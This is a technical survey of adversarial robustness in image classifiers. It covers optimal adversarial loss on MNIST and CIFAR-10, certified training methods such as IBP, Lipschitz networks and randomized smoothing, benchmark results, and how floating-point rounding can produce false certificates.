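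The training loss also depended on the network's activation function. On MNIST at a budget of 3.0, a ResNet-18 reached a training loss of 0.106 with ReLU, 1.056 with ELU (a smoother function), and 13.0 with tanh. The ELU and tanh losses are worse than the 0.693 that a classifier gets by ignoring the image.

On CIFAR-10, a network could reach the optimal loss on its training images and still perform badly on new ones. At a budget of 1.0, the training loss of a ResNet-18 under attack fell to zero, which equals the finite-sample optimum. On test images, its loss was around 1, and it classified just over half correctly under attack. At a budget of 2.0, it classified fewer than half correctly.

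### Three classes, ten classes and the cost of computing

Dai and colleagues extended the comparison to more classes in 2023. They solved the full linear program for three-class tasks with 1,000 images per class: the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST, and planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes a network when an attack changes its output. (TRADES did better than plain adversarial training here, although it had done worse in the 2021 study.)

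On CIFAR-10, the network's loss stayed near 0.6 at a budget where the optimum was close to zero. Guessing among three equally common classes gives a loss of 0.667, so the network was barely better than chance on its training images. The gap between the network's loss and the optimum was much larger than in the two-class studies.

The first of two remedies Dai and colleagues tried was to train three wide residual networks of different sizes on the CIFAR-10 task. The larger networks did better at a budget of 1, the smallest tested, but most of that advantage disappeared at larger budgets. This makes a simple lack of capacity a less likely explanation, although testing three sizes of one design cannot rule out a limit in the design itself.

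Removing hard examples from training, meaning those that even the optimal classifier cannot always get right, did not appear to help. If these examples were disrupting training, the network should have done better without them, but at a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, the loss rose from 0.57 to 0.64. Both figures cover the whole training set, including the removed images, which may account for some of the increase.

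For all ten classes, the computation used the full training sets and gave upper and lower bounds on the optimum. The adversary can often merge three or four images, but accounting for these larger conflicts made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, adding 3 million triples and 10 million quadruples to the program left the lower bound unchanged.

At small budgets, constraints on triples of conflicting examples add little to the constraints on pairs. The solution that uses only pairs sets q_v, the probability of classifying example v correctly under attack, to 0 or 1 for nearly every example. If three such examples all conflict with one another, at most one can have the value 1, so their sum is already at most 1 and the triple adds no new restriction. Triples matter only when the solution gives many examples a value near 1/2, which happened in the three-class tasks once the optimal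 loss exceeded about 0.4.

The upper bound stayed close to the lower one up to a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, then rose sharply. Adversarially trained networks and the best certified models that Dai and colleagues looked up had losses well above even the upper bound. Most pairs of classes contributed little to the optimum. On MNIST at a budget of 3, fours and nines were much harder to separate than most pairs, as were sevens and nines. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the hardest pair was birds and deer.

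Computation time rises steeply with the size of the conflicts included. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the bound from pairs took 188 seconds and the bound from triples took almost three hours. The bound from quadruples had not finished after a day. Larger budgets also create more conflicts, so the optimum is fastest to compute at the small budgets where it is zero. For two classes, the special-purpose algorithm in the 2021 study was up to 3,000 times faster than a general solver, which took more than 10,000 seconds on CIFAR-10 at any budget above 5.6.

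More recently, García Trillos and García Trillos computed cross-entropy bounds for many classes in a simple setting. A lower bound on the error rate is also a lower bound on cross-entropy, because −log q is never less than 1 − q, but it can be weak. For three equally likely examples that conflict only in pairs, the optimal error rate is 0.5 and the optimal cross-entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the adversary can merge all three, these rise to 0.67 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Computing the cross-entropy optimum directly therefore gives a tighter bound, which remains valid even if the computation leaves out the larger conflicts.

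### Why the optimum is so often zero

Two images can conflict only if the distance between them is at most twice the budget, and images from different classes are usually much further apart than that. Dai and colleagues measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of any other class. The class average ranged from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. At those distances, a deer image has no conflicts until the budget reaches 4.1, and a truck image has none until 5.5.

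A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing each number by about 0.15 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8.2, while a budget of 1 allows a change of only about 0.018 in each.

MNIST images are closer together, with average distances from 4.3 for ones to 7.1 for zeros. A few pairs are unusually close, which the averages don't show. For the digits 1, 4 and 7, the optimal loss on the full training set is already 0.0045 at a budget of 2.

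In the 2019 study's ℓ∞ results, the optimum for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5. It then jumped to 1/2, because an adversary with that budget can turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey. On CIFAR-10 the optimum stayed at zero up to a budget of 0.2, but the defences of the time worked only up to 0.1.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured ℓ∞ distances in four full training sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs grouped into nine broad classes).

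| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Closest pair with different labels | Budget at which conflicts begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

The last two rows leave out a few images. One SVHN image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three Restricted ImageNet images appear both as cats and as dogs. Every classifier must get at least one copy of each wrong, even without an adversary. On SVHN this adds one error in 73,257 images, so the optimum is just above zero.

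Yang and colleagues also prove that separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and label each point with the class that has the nearest member. If the adversary moves an input x by less than r, the new point is still less than r from x, which belongs to the correct class. By the triangle inequality, it is more than r from every member of any other class. The nearest class is therefore still the correct one, so the classifier makes no errors at any budget below r. (At exactly r there can be ties.)

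This classifier also provides its own robustness certificate. It compares a point's distances to each class, and moving the point changes each distance by at most the length of the move. The distances therefore certify that the label is stable, and the certified loss on separated data is zero.

The proof does not show that a neural network can represent such a classifier. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained ordinary network architectures with the test images included in the training data. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, the networks' accuracy under attack on those images was 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack does not prove robustness, but these results suggest that the architectures are expressive enough to fit these datasets robustly.

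Without access to the test images, the results were much worse. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave about 93% accuracy under attack on training images but 43.5% on test images. TRADES reached 48.6% on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised this to 52.3% and cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 43 to 26 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

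The separation argument does not fully support that conclusion, because a robust classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there is a family of distributions where this happens. Each distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a learning algorithm can easily find a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. But every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy over the family.

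In the construction, the robust classifier takes the sign of certain features, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and then applies a labelling function to those signs. A learner has to infer that function from examples, and a dataset of the given size does not contain enough information. The distributions are specially constructed, so the theorem does not establish how much data natural images would require.

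The separation argument also treats every label as certain, an assumption that some estimates of the population optimum drop.

### Why the finite-sample optimum is too low on average

The optimum computed on a finite sample is provably lower, on average, than the optimum for the underlying distribution, so a zero optimum on a dataset does not imply a zero optimum for the distribution.

Let Lₙ(h) be the adversarial loss of a classifier h on a random sample of n examples, and let L*ₙ be the lowest such loss that any classifier achieves on that sample. For every fixed h, L*ₙ ≤ Lₙ(h). Averaging over all possible samples turns the right-hand side into L(h), the loss of h on the whole distribution, so

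average of L*ₙ ≤ L(h) for every h.

This holds for every classifier, including the best one, so the average of L*ₙ is at most L*. The finite-sample optimum can be lower on average because its classifier can fit the random variation in each sample, while the population optimum requires one classifier for all samples.

Suppose that every input is identical and a fair coin decides its label. Then no classifier can achieve an expected loss below L* = 1/2. On a sample of one, the best classifier predicts the observed label, so its loss is zero. With two examples, the labels agree half the time, so the average optimum is 1/4. It rises to 5/16 with four examples and about 0.46 with a hundred.

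The average optimal loss never falls as the sample grows. Leaving out each example in turn from a sample of n + 1 gives n + 1 smaller samples. The best classifier for the full sample has the same loss there as it has on average over the smaller samples. Each smaller sample has its own best classifier, which does at least as well, so the average optimal loss for n examples is no higher than for n + 1.

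In the 2021 study, the optimum rose with the number of images, although the share of pairs in conflict hardly changed. If one pair in 10,000 conflicts, an image has 0.1 conflicts on average when the other class has 1,000 images, and 0.5 when it has 5,000. With more images, a larger share of them therefore have at least one conflict, and the largest matching covers a larger share of the dataset.

Dai and colleagues computed the optimum for the digits 1, 4 and 7 on three sets of MNIST images:

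| ℓ2 budget | Test set (about 1,000 per class) | 1,000 training images per class | Full training set (about 6,000 per class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 |
| 2.5 | 0.0149 | 0.0193 | 0.0260 |
| 3 | 0.0773 | 0.0877 | 0.1098 |
| 3.5 | 0.2181 | 0.2283 | 0.2587 |

The two smaller sets give similar results, but the full training set gives a higher optimum at every budget. At a budget of 3, the optimum on the full set is 25% higher than on the training subset, and at a budget of 2 it is more than twice as high. The relative error is therefore largest at small budgets, where researchers usually test networks. The full training set is also a finite sample, so its figures are probably still too low, by an unknown amount.

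The bias can be severe in high dimensions. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues drew samples from two Gaussian classes for which they could calculate the population optimum exactly. The finite-sample optimum was close to the population value in two dimensions but far too low in 100, because sampled points in high dimensions lie far apart even when the distributions overlap.

An extreme case shows how misleading this can be. If both classes follow the same standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, L* is 1/2 even without an adversary. But two random points are typically about 14 apart, and with 1,000 points per class, even the closest of the million cross-class pairs is usually more than 9 apart. The finite-sample optimum is then usually zero at every ℓ2 budget up to 4.5.

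Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not distributions. They argue that close pairs must be rare because test images are also far from training images of other classes, at least 0.220 apart on CIFAR-10. But new points from the two identical Gaussian classes would also be far from every earlier point of the other class. Cats and horses plainly do not have identical distributions, but distances between sampled images cannot establish that L* for CIFAR-10 is close to zero at the usual budgets, although it may well be.

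## What certified classifiers prove and the losses they reach

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best certified losses are around 60%. The proof method determines how much of that loss can be verification gap.

### Interval bound propagation

A small network is enough to show how the proofs work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

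The correct class gets the score h₁, and the other class gets h₂ + 0.35. The network is right whenever the margin, h₁ − h₂ − 0.35, is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.4), the hidden units are 1.0 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.45. Suppose the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range:

1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
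2. x₁ + x₂ therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and x₁ − x₂ between −0.2 and 0.6.
3. ReLU leaves the first range alone and raises the bottom of the second to 0.
4. The correct score is at least 0.6 and the other score is at most 0.95, so the margin is at least −0.35.

The bound is negative, so IBP gives no certificate, but the network is robust at this input because the true minimum of the margin is 0.05. The unit h₁ falls to 0.6 only at (0.4, 0.2), and h₂ rises to 0.6 only at (0.8, 0.2), so no single point produces both values. IBP's bound is too loose because it bounds each unit separately, without accounting for their dependence on the same inputs.

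With a budget of ε, the IBP bound on the margin here is 0.45 − 4ε, which stays positive for ε below 0.1125, half the true limit of 0.225. The verification gap counts examples rather than measuring how loose the bounds are. At ε = 0.1, IBP certifies this input, so the gap is zero even though the bound is loose. The gap can therefore be zero on a whole dataset if the network's margins are large enough for the loose bounds to stay positive.

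### Tighter relaxations with branch and bound

A linear relaxation keeps more information by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The difference x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, so the relaxation draws a straight line above the ReLU curve from −0.2 to 0.6, which gives h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Substituting this into the margin gives

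margin ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.5,

and the right-hand side is never below −0.05. That is much better than −0.35, but still not a proof.

Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into two cases at the undecided unit, h₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.05. Where x₁ < x₂, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.35, which is at least 0.25. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is provably correct for every perturbation within the budget.

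With enough splits, this procedure settles every case, so its verification gap is zero in principle. But n undecided units can require up to 2ⁿ cases, so researchers set a time limit, often 1,000 seconds per image, and count every unresolved image as uncertified.

For adversarially trained networks, the verifier's time limit can almost entirely determine how many images are certified. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10 that resisted attacks on 72% of test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, certified none of the first ten images within the time limit. De Palma similarly certified only 1.2% of 500 images at 2/255 and none at 8/255. De Palma certified a larger share on TinyImageNet, a set of small colour photographs in 200 classes, with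 17.4% of the first 500 images certified for an adversarially trained network at 1/255.

More computing time helps less than expected when training has already made a network easy to verify. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the time limit for verification on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100. The ranking of the best networks stayed the same, while the total verification time for one training method fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

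### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A network's scores have Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the vector of scores by more than L times that distance. Under an ℓ2 budget, no change smaller than

margin / (√2 · L)

can alter the prediction. The √2 is there because the adversary can lower the top score and raise its rival at the same time.

In the two-unit network, the first layer multiplies every distance by √2 and the ReLU units never increase distances, so L is at most √2. The certified radius at (0.6, 0.4) is therefore 0.45/2 = 0.225. The nearest point where the prediction changes is (0.6, 0.175), which is also 0.225 away, so the certificate is exact. At (0.4, 0.6), the certified radius is only 0.325, although the adversary needs to move the input by 0.425 to change the prediction.

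Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid value of L for a deep network, but it is usually too large to be useful. A large margin does not prove robustness if L is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network's margin on one CIFAR-10 image falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

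Most designs get L = 1 by making the weight matrices orthogonal or nearly so, since an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices, so they stay orthogonal during training up to a small numerical error. It also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions, which preserves length too, and it scales this design to 2 billion parameters. The attention layers in most large language models have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method does not apply to them directly.

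The verification gap is zero for linear classifiers with two classes, as it was for the Gaussian distributions earlier, and for signed-distance classifiers, whose score at each input equals the distance to the decision boundary. For other networks, a single L must be large enough for the steepest part of the whole input space, so the certificate is usually too small at other inputs. But it takes only one run of the network to compute.

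### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a new one that comes with a certificate. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input and answers with the label that the base classifier gives most often. If that label has probability p > 1/2, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With σ = 0.5, for example, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and p = 0.99 gives 1.16.

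The formula holds because Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier, so moving the input by r can lower it by at most r/σ. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is therefore a Lipschitz method whose constant comes from noise instead of orthogonal weights. A slightly more general formula also uses the probability of the second most likely label, and reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p) when that probability is 1 − p.

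Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence bound, which has a small probability of being wrong. If that probability is 0.1% per image, the expected number of false certificates in a test set of 10,000 images is at most ten. When the lower bound is 1/2 or less, the method abstains, and the image counts towards the certified loss.

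Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all n samples agree, the 99.9% lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n). With 1,500 samples the bound is 0.9954, so the certified radius cannot exceed 2.6σ. With 100,000 samples the limit is 3.8σ.

The verification gap can be zero if p is known exactly. For example, if the base classifier's boundary is a plane at distance t from the input, then p = Φ(t/σ) and the certified radius is t, the true distance. When the boundary is curved, the smoothed classifier is usually robust beyond the certified radius.

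### What "optimal" means for a smoothing radius

The literature often calls the smoothing radius optimal. According to *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, by Cullen, Montague and colleagues, this means that no larger ℓ2 radius can be certified from the class scores at the input alone. Many base classifiers give the same scores, and the radius has to be valid for all of them, including the one with the flat boundary.

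This kind of optimality is unrelated to L*, which is a minimum over classifiers. For example, suppose a base classifier always outputs "A" on a dataset with equally many examples of A and B. It has p = 1 everywhere, so its exact smoothing radius is infinite, which is optimal in this sense. But its certified loss is 1/2, even if the two classes are so far apart that L* is zero.

A certificate can prove a larger radius for a particular smoothed classifier by using more information than p. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues prove in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier at one point determine it everywhere. Knowing all of these derivatives would give the exact safe region, at least for a classifier that abstains wherever no label has a probability above 1/2. In practice, they estimate only the first derivative, which enlarges the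 ℓ1 certificates considerably but the ℓ2 certificates only a little.

Several groups proved that if a smoothed classifier is to stay accurate, certificates based on class scores alone can guarantee only small ℓ∞ radii, which shrink roughly as 1/√d for inputs with d coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 2.3/255. Mohapatra and colleagues show that these results do not extend to certificates that use derivatives, so the limit applies to the method of proof rather than to the classifiers.

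Cullen and colleagues use nearby points instead. If a neighbouring input has a certified ball large enough to enclose the ball around the original input, the original radius can grow. They report larger certificates for more than 80% of TinyImageNet images, with an average increase of 5%. The Lipschitz property above implies that the exact ℓ2 radius cannot change by more than the distance between two inputs, so one neighbour's ball can never enclose a larger ball around the original input than the one it already has. Real gains must come from combining several balls or from the limits on pixel values. Sampling error can also produce apparent gains, because a search over many neighbours tends to select overestimated radii.

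### Training on attacks and bounds together

Verifiers do poorly on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so certified training includes the proof in the training loop. The ideal objective for each image is the worst cross-entropy within the budget. An attack gives a lower bound on this value, and IBP gives an upper bound. Early methods trained on the IBP bound alone, raising the budget slowly from zero to keep training stable. The resulting networks were easy to verify but misclassified many unaltered images.

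Oddly, IBP works better in training than tighter relaxations do, apparently because tighter ones make the objective less smooth. The best recent methods keep IBP but give it only a small weight next to an attack. One of them, CC-IBP, mixes the two margins before it computes the cross-entropy:

mixed margin = (1 − α) · (margin under attack) + α · (IBP bound on the margin).

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure IBP training. In the two-unit example, a perfect attack finds a margin of 0.05 and IBP gives −0.35. The mixed margin is 0.01 for α = 0.1 and −0.15 for α = 0.5, so a larger α pushes the network harder towards weights that IBP can bound well. The related method MTL-IBP averages the two cross-entropies instead of the margins, and another, SABR, runs IBP on a small box around the attacked input.

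A mixed margin is not a valid bound, so a low training loss does not prove that the classifier is robust. Branch and bound provides that proof after training.

When Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and attack-tested accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the network became too hard to verify.

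### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 are designed to recover some of the accuracy lost in certified training. Each trains a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher of the same architecture, and uses IBP to keep the student verifiable.

CC-Dist, by De Palma, trains the student to match the teacher's features, the activations just before the last layer. To the CC-IBP loss, it adds a penalty on the squared distance between the teacher's features on the unaltered image and the student's features under perturbation. The penalty covers the student's features both under attack and at their IBP bounds, mixed with the same α. Averaged over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist raised standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by a point but certified accuracy hardly changed.

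AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, is simpler. It compares output probabilities instead of features, and it keeps the teacher out of the IBP calculation:

loss = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x) + α · (IBP cross-entropy),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin. Here the target is finite, since the student only has to match the teacher's probabilities.

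When Melis and colleagues ran AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher and settings on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 65.2% and CC-Dist 59.8%. But those settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own best certified accuracy for CC-Dist is 64.6%. CC-Dist also had higher accuracy under attack in the same comparison, at 70.0% against 68.4%, so its lower certified accuracy reflects a network that was harder to verify but not necessarily less robust.

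### The best current results

The table gives the highest certified accuracies in these papers, in per cent, and some lower ones where the paper also gives an attack-tested accuracy for the same network. The attack-tested accuracies come from AutoAttack, and a dash means the paper gives none.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Attack-tested accuracy |
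|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25 | 98.53 | 98.55 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.52 | 94.00 | – |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85 | 93.98 | 94.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 68.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | CC-Dist (mean of six runs) | 81.59 | 64.43 | 70.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 |
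| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75 | 30.67 | – |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 28.19 | 31.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 68.6 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 55.8 | – |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | – |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ2, 72/255 | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 25.9 | – |
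| TinyImageNet | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 18.0 | – |

The retuned results come from Kaulen and colleagues. SortNet, an older Lipschitz-bounded network designed for the ℓ∞ norm, is well ahead of the ReLU networks at 8/255 but well behind them at 2/255, where it certifies 56.94%.

For each AD-CERT network, the difference between the last two columns is an upper limit on the verification gap. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this limit is 0.85 percentage points, so a perfect verifier could lower the certified loss from 64.2% to 63.3% at best. The limit is 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 3.0 points on TinyImageNet. Almost all of these networks' certified loss is therefore true adversarial loss.

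Certified training reduces robustness surprisingly little if the architecture stays the same. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained teacher for AD-CERT had an accuracy of 41.99% under attack, about 5 points above the student's, although its standard accuracy was almost 20 points higher. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the teacher's accuracy under attack was 93.83%, which is below the student's certified accuracy.

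Much larger networks are far more accurate under attack. According to Brau and colleagues, the record for attack-tested accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, set by a network trained on 300 million generated images. That record is for the ℓ∞ benchmark at 8/255, where SortNet certifies 40%. The two figures come from different networks with very different training data, so the 34-point difference does not measure a verification gap.

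Generated data also helps Lipschitz-bounded networks, and the LipNeXt results for CIFAR-10 in the table depend on it. Without it, the best certified accuracy of Hu and colleagues at 36/255 was 73.2%, and their larger network did worse than their smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255. An older design had a higher certified accuracy than both at 108/255, 49.0%, although its standard accuracy was only 71.6%. On full-size ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest network of Hu and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255, and a version trained for larger changes reached 22.4% at a budget of 1.

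Recent smoothing results are harder to compare with these. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ℓ1 radii, measured on two small, cheap computers. At a radius of 0.5 they were 83.8% on one and 85.0% on the other, and at a radius of 3 they were 75.7% and 77.0%. An ℓ1 budget of 0.5 allows far fewer changes than an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and smoothing certificates also have a small probability of being false.

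### How much of the progress is tuning

Kaulen and colleagues suspected that some certified training methods looked better than others only because their inventors had tuned them more carefully. They tuned IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP (which mixes IBP with a tighter relaxation) using 300 training runs each per benchmark. They used an automatic search to look for the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy, rather than a single best setting.

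The search found settings that improved nearly all the published results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's best certified accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.9%, and its standard accuracy rose from 67.6% to 76.3%. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy rose from 27.7% to 30.7%, 2.5 points above the newer AD-CERT.

At the larger budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, years of new training methods have changed the certified accuracy of ReLU networks very little. Plain IBP, the oldest of the four methods, reached 35.35%, and AD-CERT reached 35.84%. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as noise, because retraining with a different random seed can produce them.

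The re-evaluation also found that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by accuracy on the test set, a problem that affects its own main results too. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. Test results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255, though having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop. Each certificate for a test image is still valid, but the certified accuracy of a network tuned on the test set is probably too high as an estimate for new images.

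### Certificates and rounding

Almost all of these proofs assume that the network computes with real numbers, but actual networks use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. If rounding changes the scores by more than the proof's margin, the certificate is false.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that Murray and two colleagues had formally verified earlier, with a computer-checked proof of correctness. Its conservative Lipschitz bounds did not fully absorb rounding error. For networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Murray found inputs with false certificates, though only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search on ordinary test images at the usual budgets, from 0.141 to 0.3, found none.

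Someone who can tamper with the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel almost exactly, so the certifier's calculation stays practically the same. In floating-point arithmetic, adding such a large number rounds away the small differences that decide the label. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at a budget of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and at least 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certificates issued for CIFAR-10.

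Errors in the certifier can matter more than rounding in the network. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code reported that a network was certifiably robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, but attacks within that budget succeeded on more images than that figure allows. Such errors often come from power iteration, a quick way to estimate how far a weight matrix can stretch its input. Power iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem because it approaches from above. Brau and colleagues also warn that low-precision training like that used for LipNeXt makes the Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

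Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. The new check bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the budget, and certifies an input only if the margin exceeds both this bound and the usual Lipschitz term. It rejected every false certificate the searches had found, and takes milliseconds per image. The stricter check removed few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment restored most of those removed.

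## Estimates of the limit for the underlying distribution

The optimal loss on a finite sample is, on average, lower than the optimal loss on the underlying distribution, so estimating a limit for the distribution requires an assumption about unsampled inputs. Zhang and Sun estimate a density for each class and conclude that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Other researchers use the geometry of the inputs to study how many of them must lie close to a classifier's errors. Neither approach yields a valid lower bound on L* for images, although part of Zhang and Sun's argument yields one when the densities are known.

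### Bayes error and blurring

Bayes error is the average, over inputs, of the chance that the most likely label is wrong. If images with the same pixel values show a cat 90% of the time and a dog 10% of the time, the chance of error for that input is 0.1. Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness increases this error. A robust classifier must give the label of x to every point in N(x), so they replace each example x with a random point from N(x) and keep the label. They prove that blurring the distribution this way never reduces the Bayes error. Blurring usually increases the error because the classes overlap more.

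They tested this on two artificial two-dimensional datasets with two classes each, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. On Moons, two interlocking half-circles with Gaussian noise, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. On Chan, whose density changes more sharply, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%.

Their cap on certified accuracy takes more steps:

1. Blur the distribution over the budget.
2. Find the classifier g that gives the most likely label at each point of the blurred distribution.
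3. Count every blurred input within the budget of g's decision boundary as an error.
4. For the other blurred inputs, add the chance that g's label is wrong.
5. Subtract the total from 1.

On Moons, this gives an upper limit of 85.72%. A small network reached 84.24% certified accuracy with certified training, compared with about 80% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the limit is 67.49%, and the best certified accuracy that Zhang and Sun cite, from 2023, is 62.84%. They take the small gaps as evidence that the data, as well as the training methods, limit certified accuracy.

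A stricter criterion requires a classifier to match the true label of every neighbour as well as the label of x. Under it, the certified accuracy on Moons falls below 10⁻⁷. Both classes of Moons have some density everywhere, so with enough samples every neighbourhood contains both labels and every classifier fails. This criterion is therefore much harsher than the adversarial loss, and the caps of 85.72% and 67.49% are not based on it.

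### A constant classifier above the cap

The formula can give a cap that a real classifier exceeds, as in the following three-point example, which is not from Zhang and Sun's paper. Class A has points at 0 (weight 0.45) and 2 (weight 0.25), class B has one point at 1 (weight 0.30), and the budget is 0.6. A classifier that always answers "A" is right on both A points under any perturbation, so its robust accuracy is 0.70. No classifier does better, because the adversary can move the B point and either A point to the same place. Hence L* = 0.30.

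Blurring spreads each point evenly over an interval of length 1.2. Class A then has density 0.375 from −0.6 to 0.6 and about 0.208 from 1.4 to 2.6, while class B has density 0.25 from 0.4 to 1.6. The best classifier g for this blurred distribution predicts A up to 0.6, B from 0.6 to 1.6, and A above 1.6. Everything within 0.6 of those two boundaries counts as an error, which excludes the interval from 0 to 2.2. The remaining mass is 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.225 on the left and 0.208 × 0.4 ≈ 0.083 on the right. The cap is therefore about 0.31, less than half of what the constant classifier achieves.

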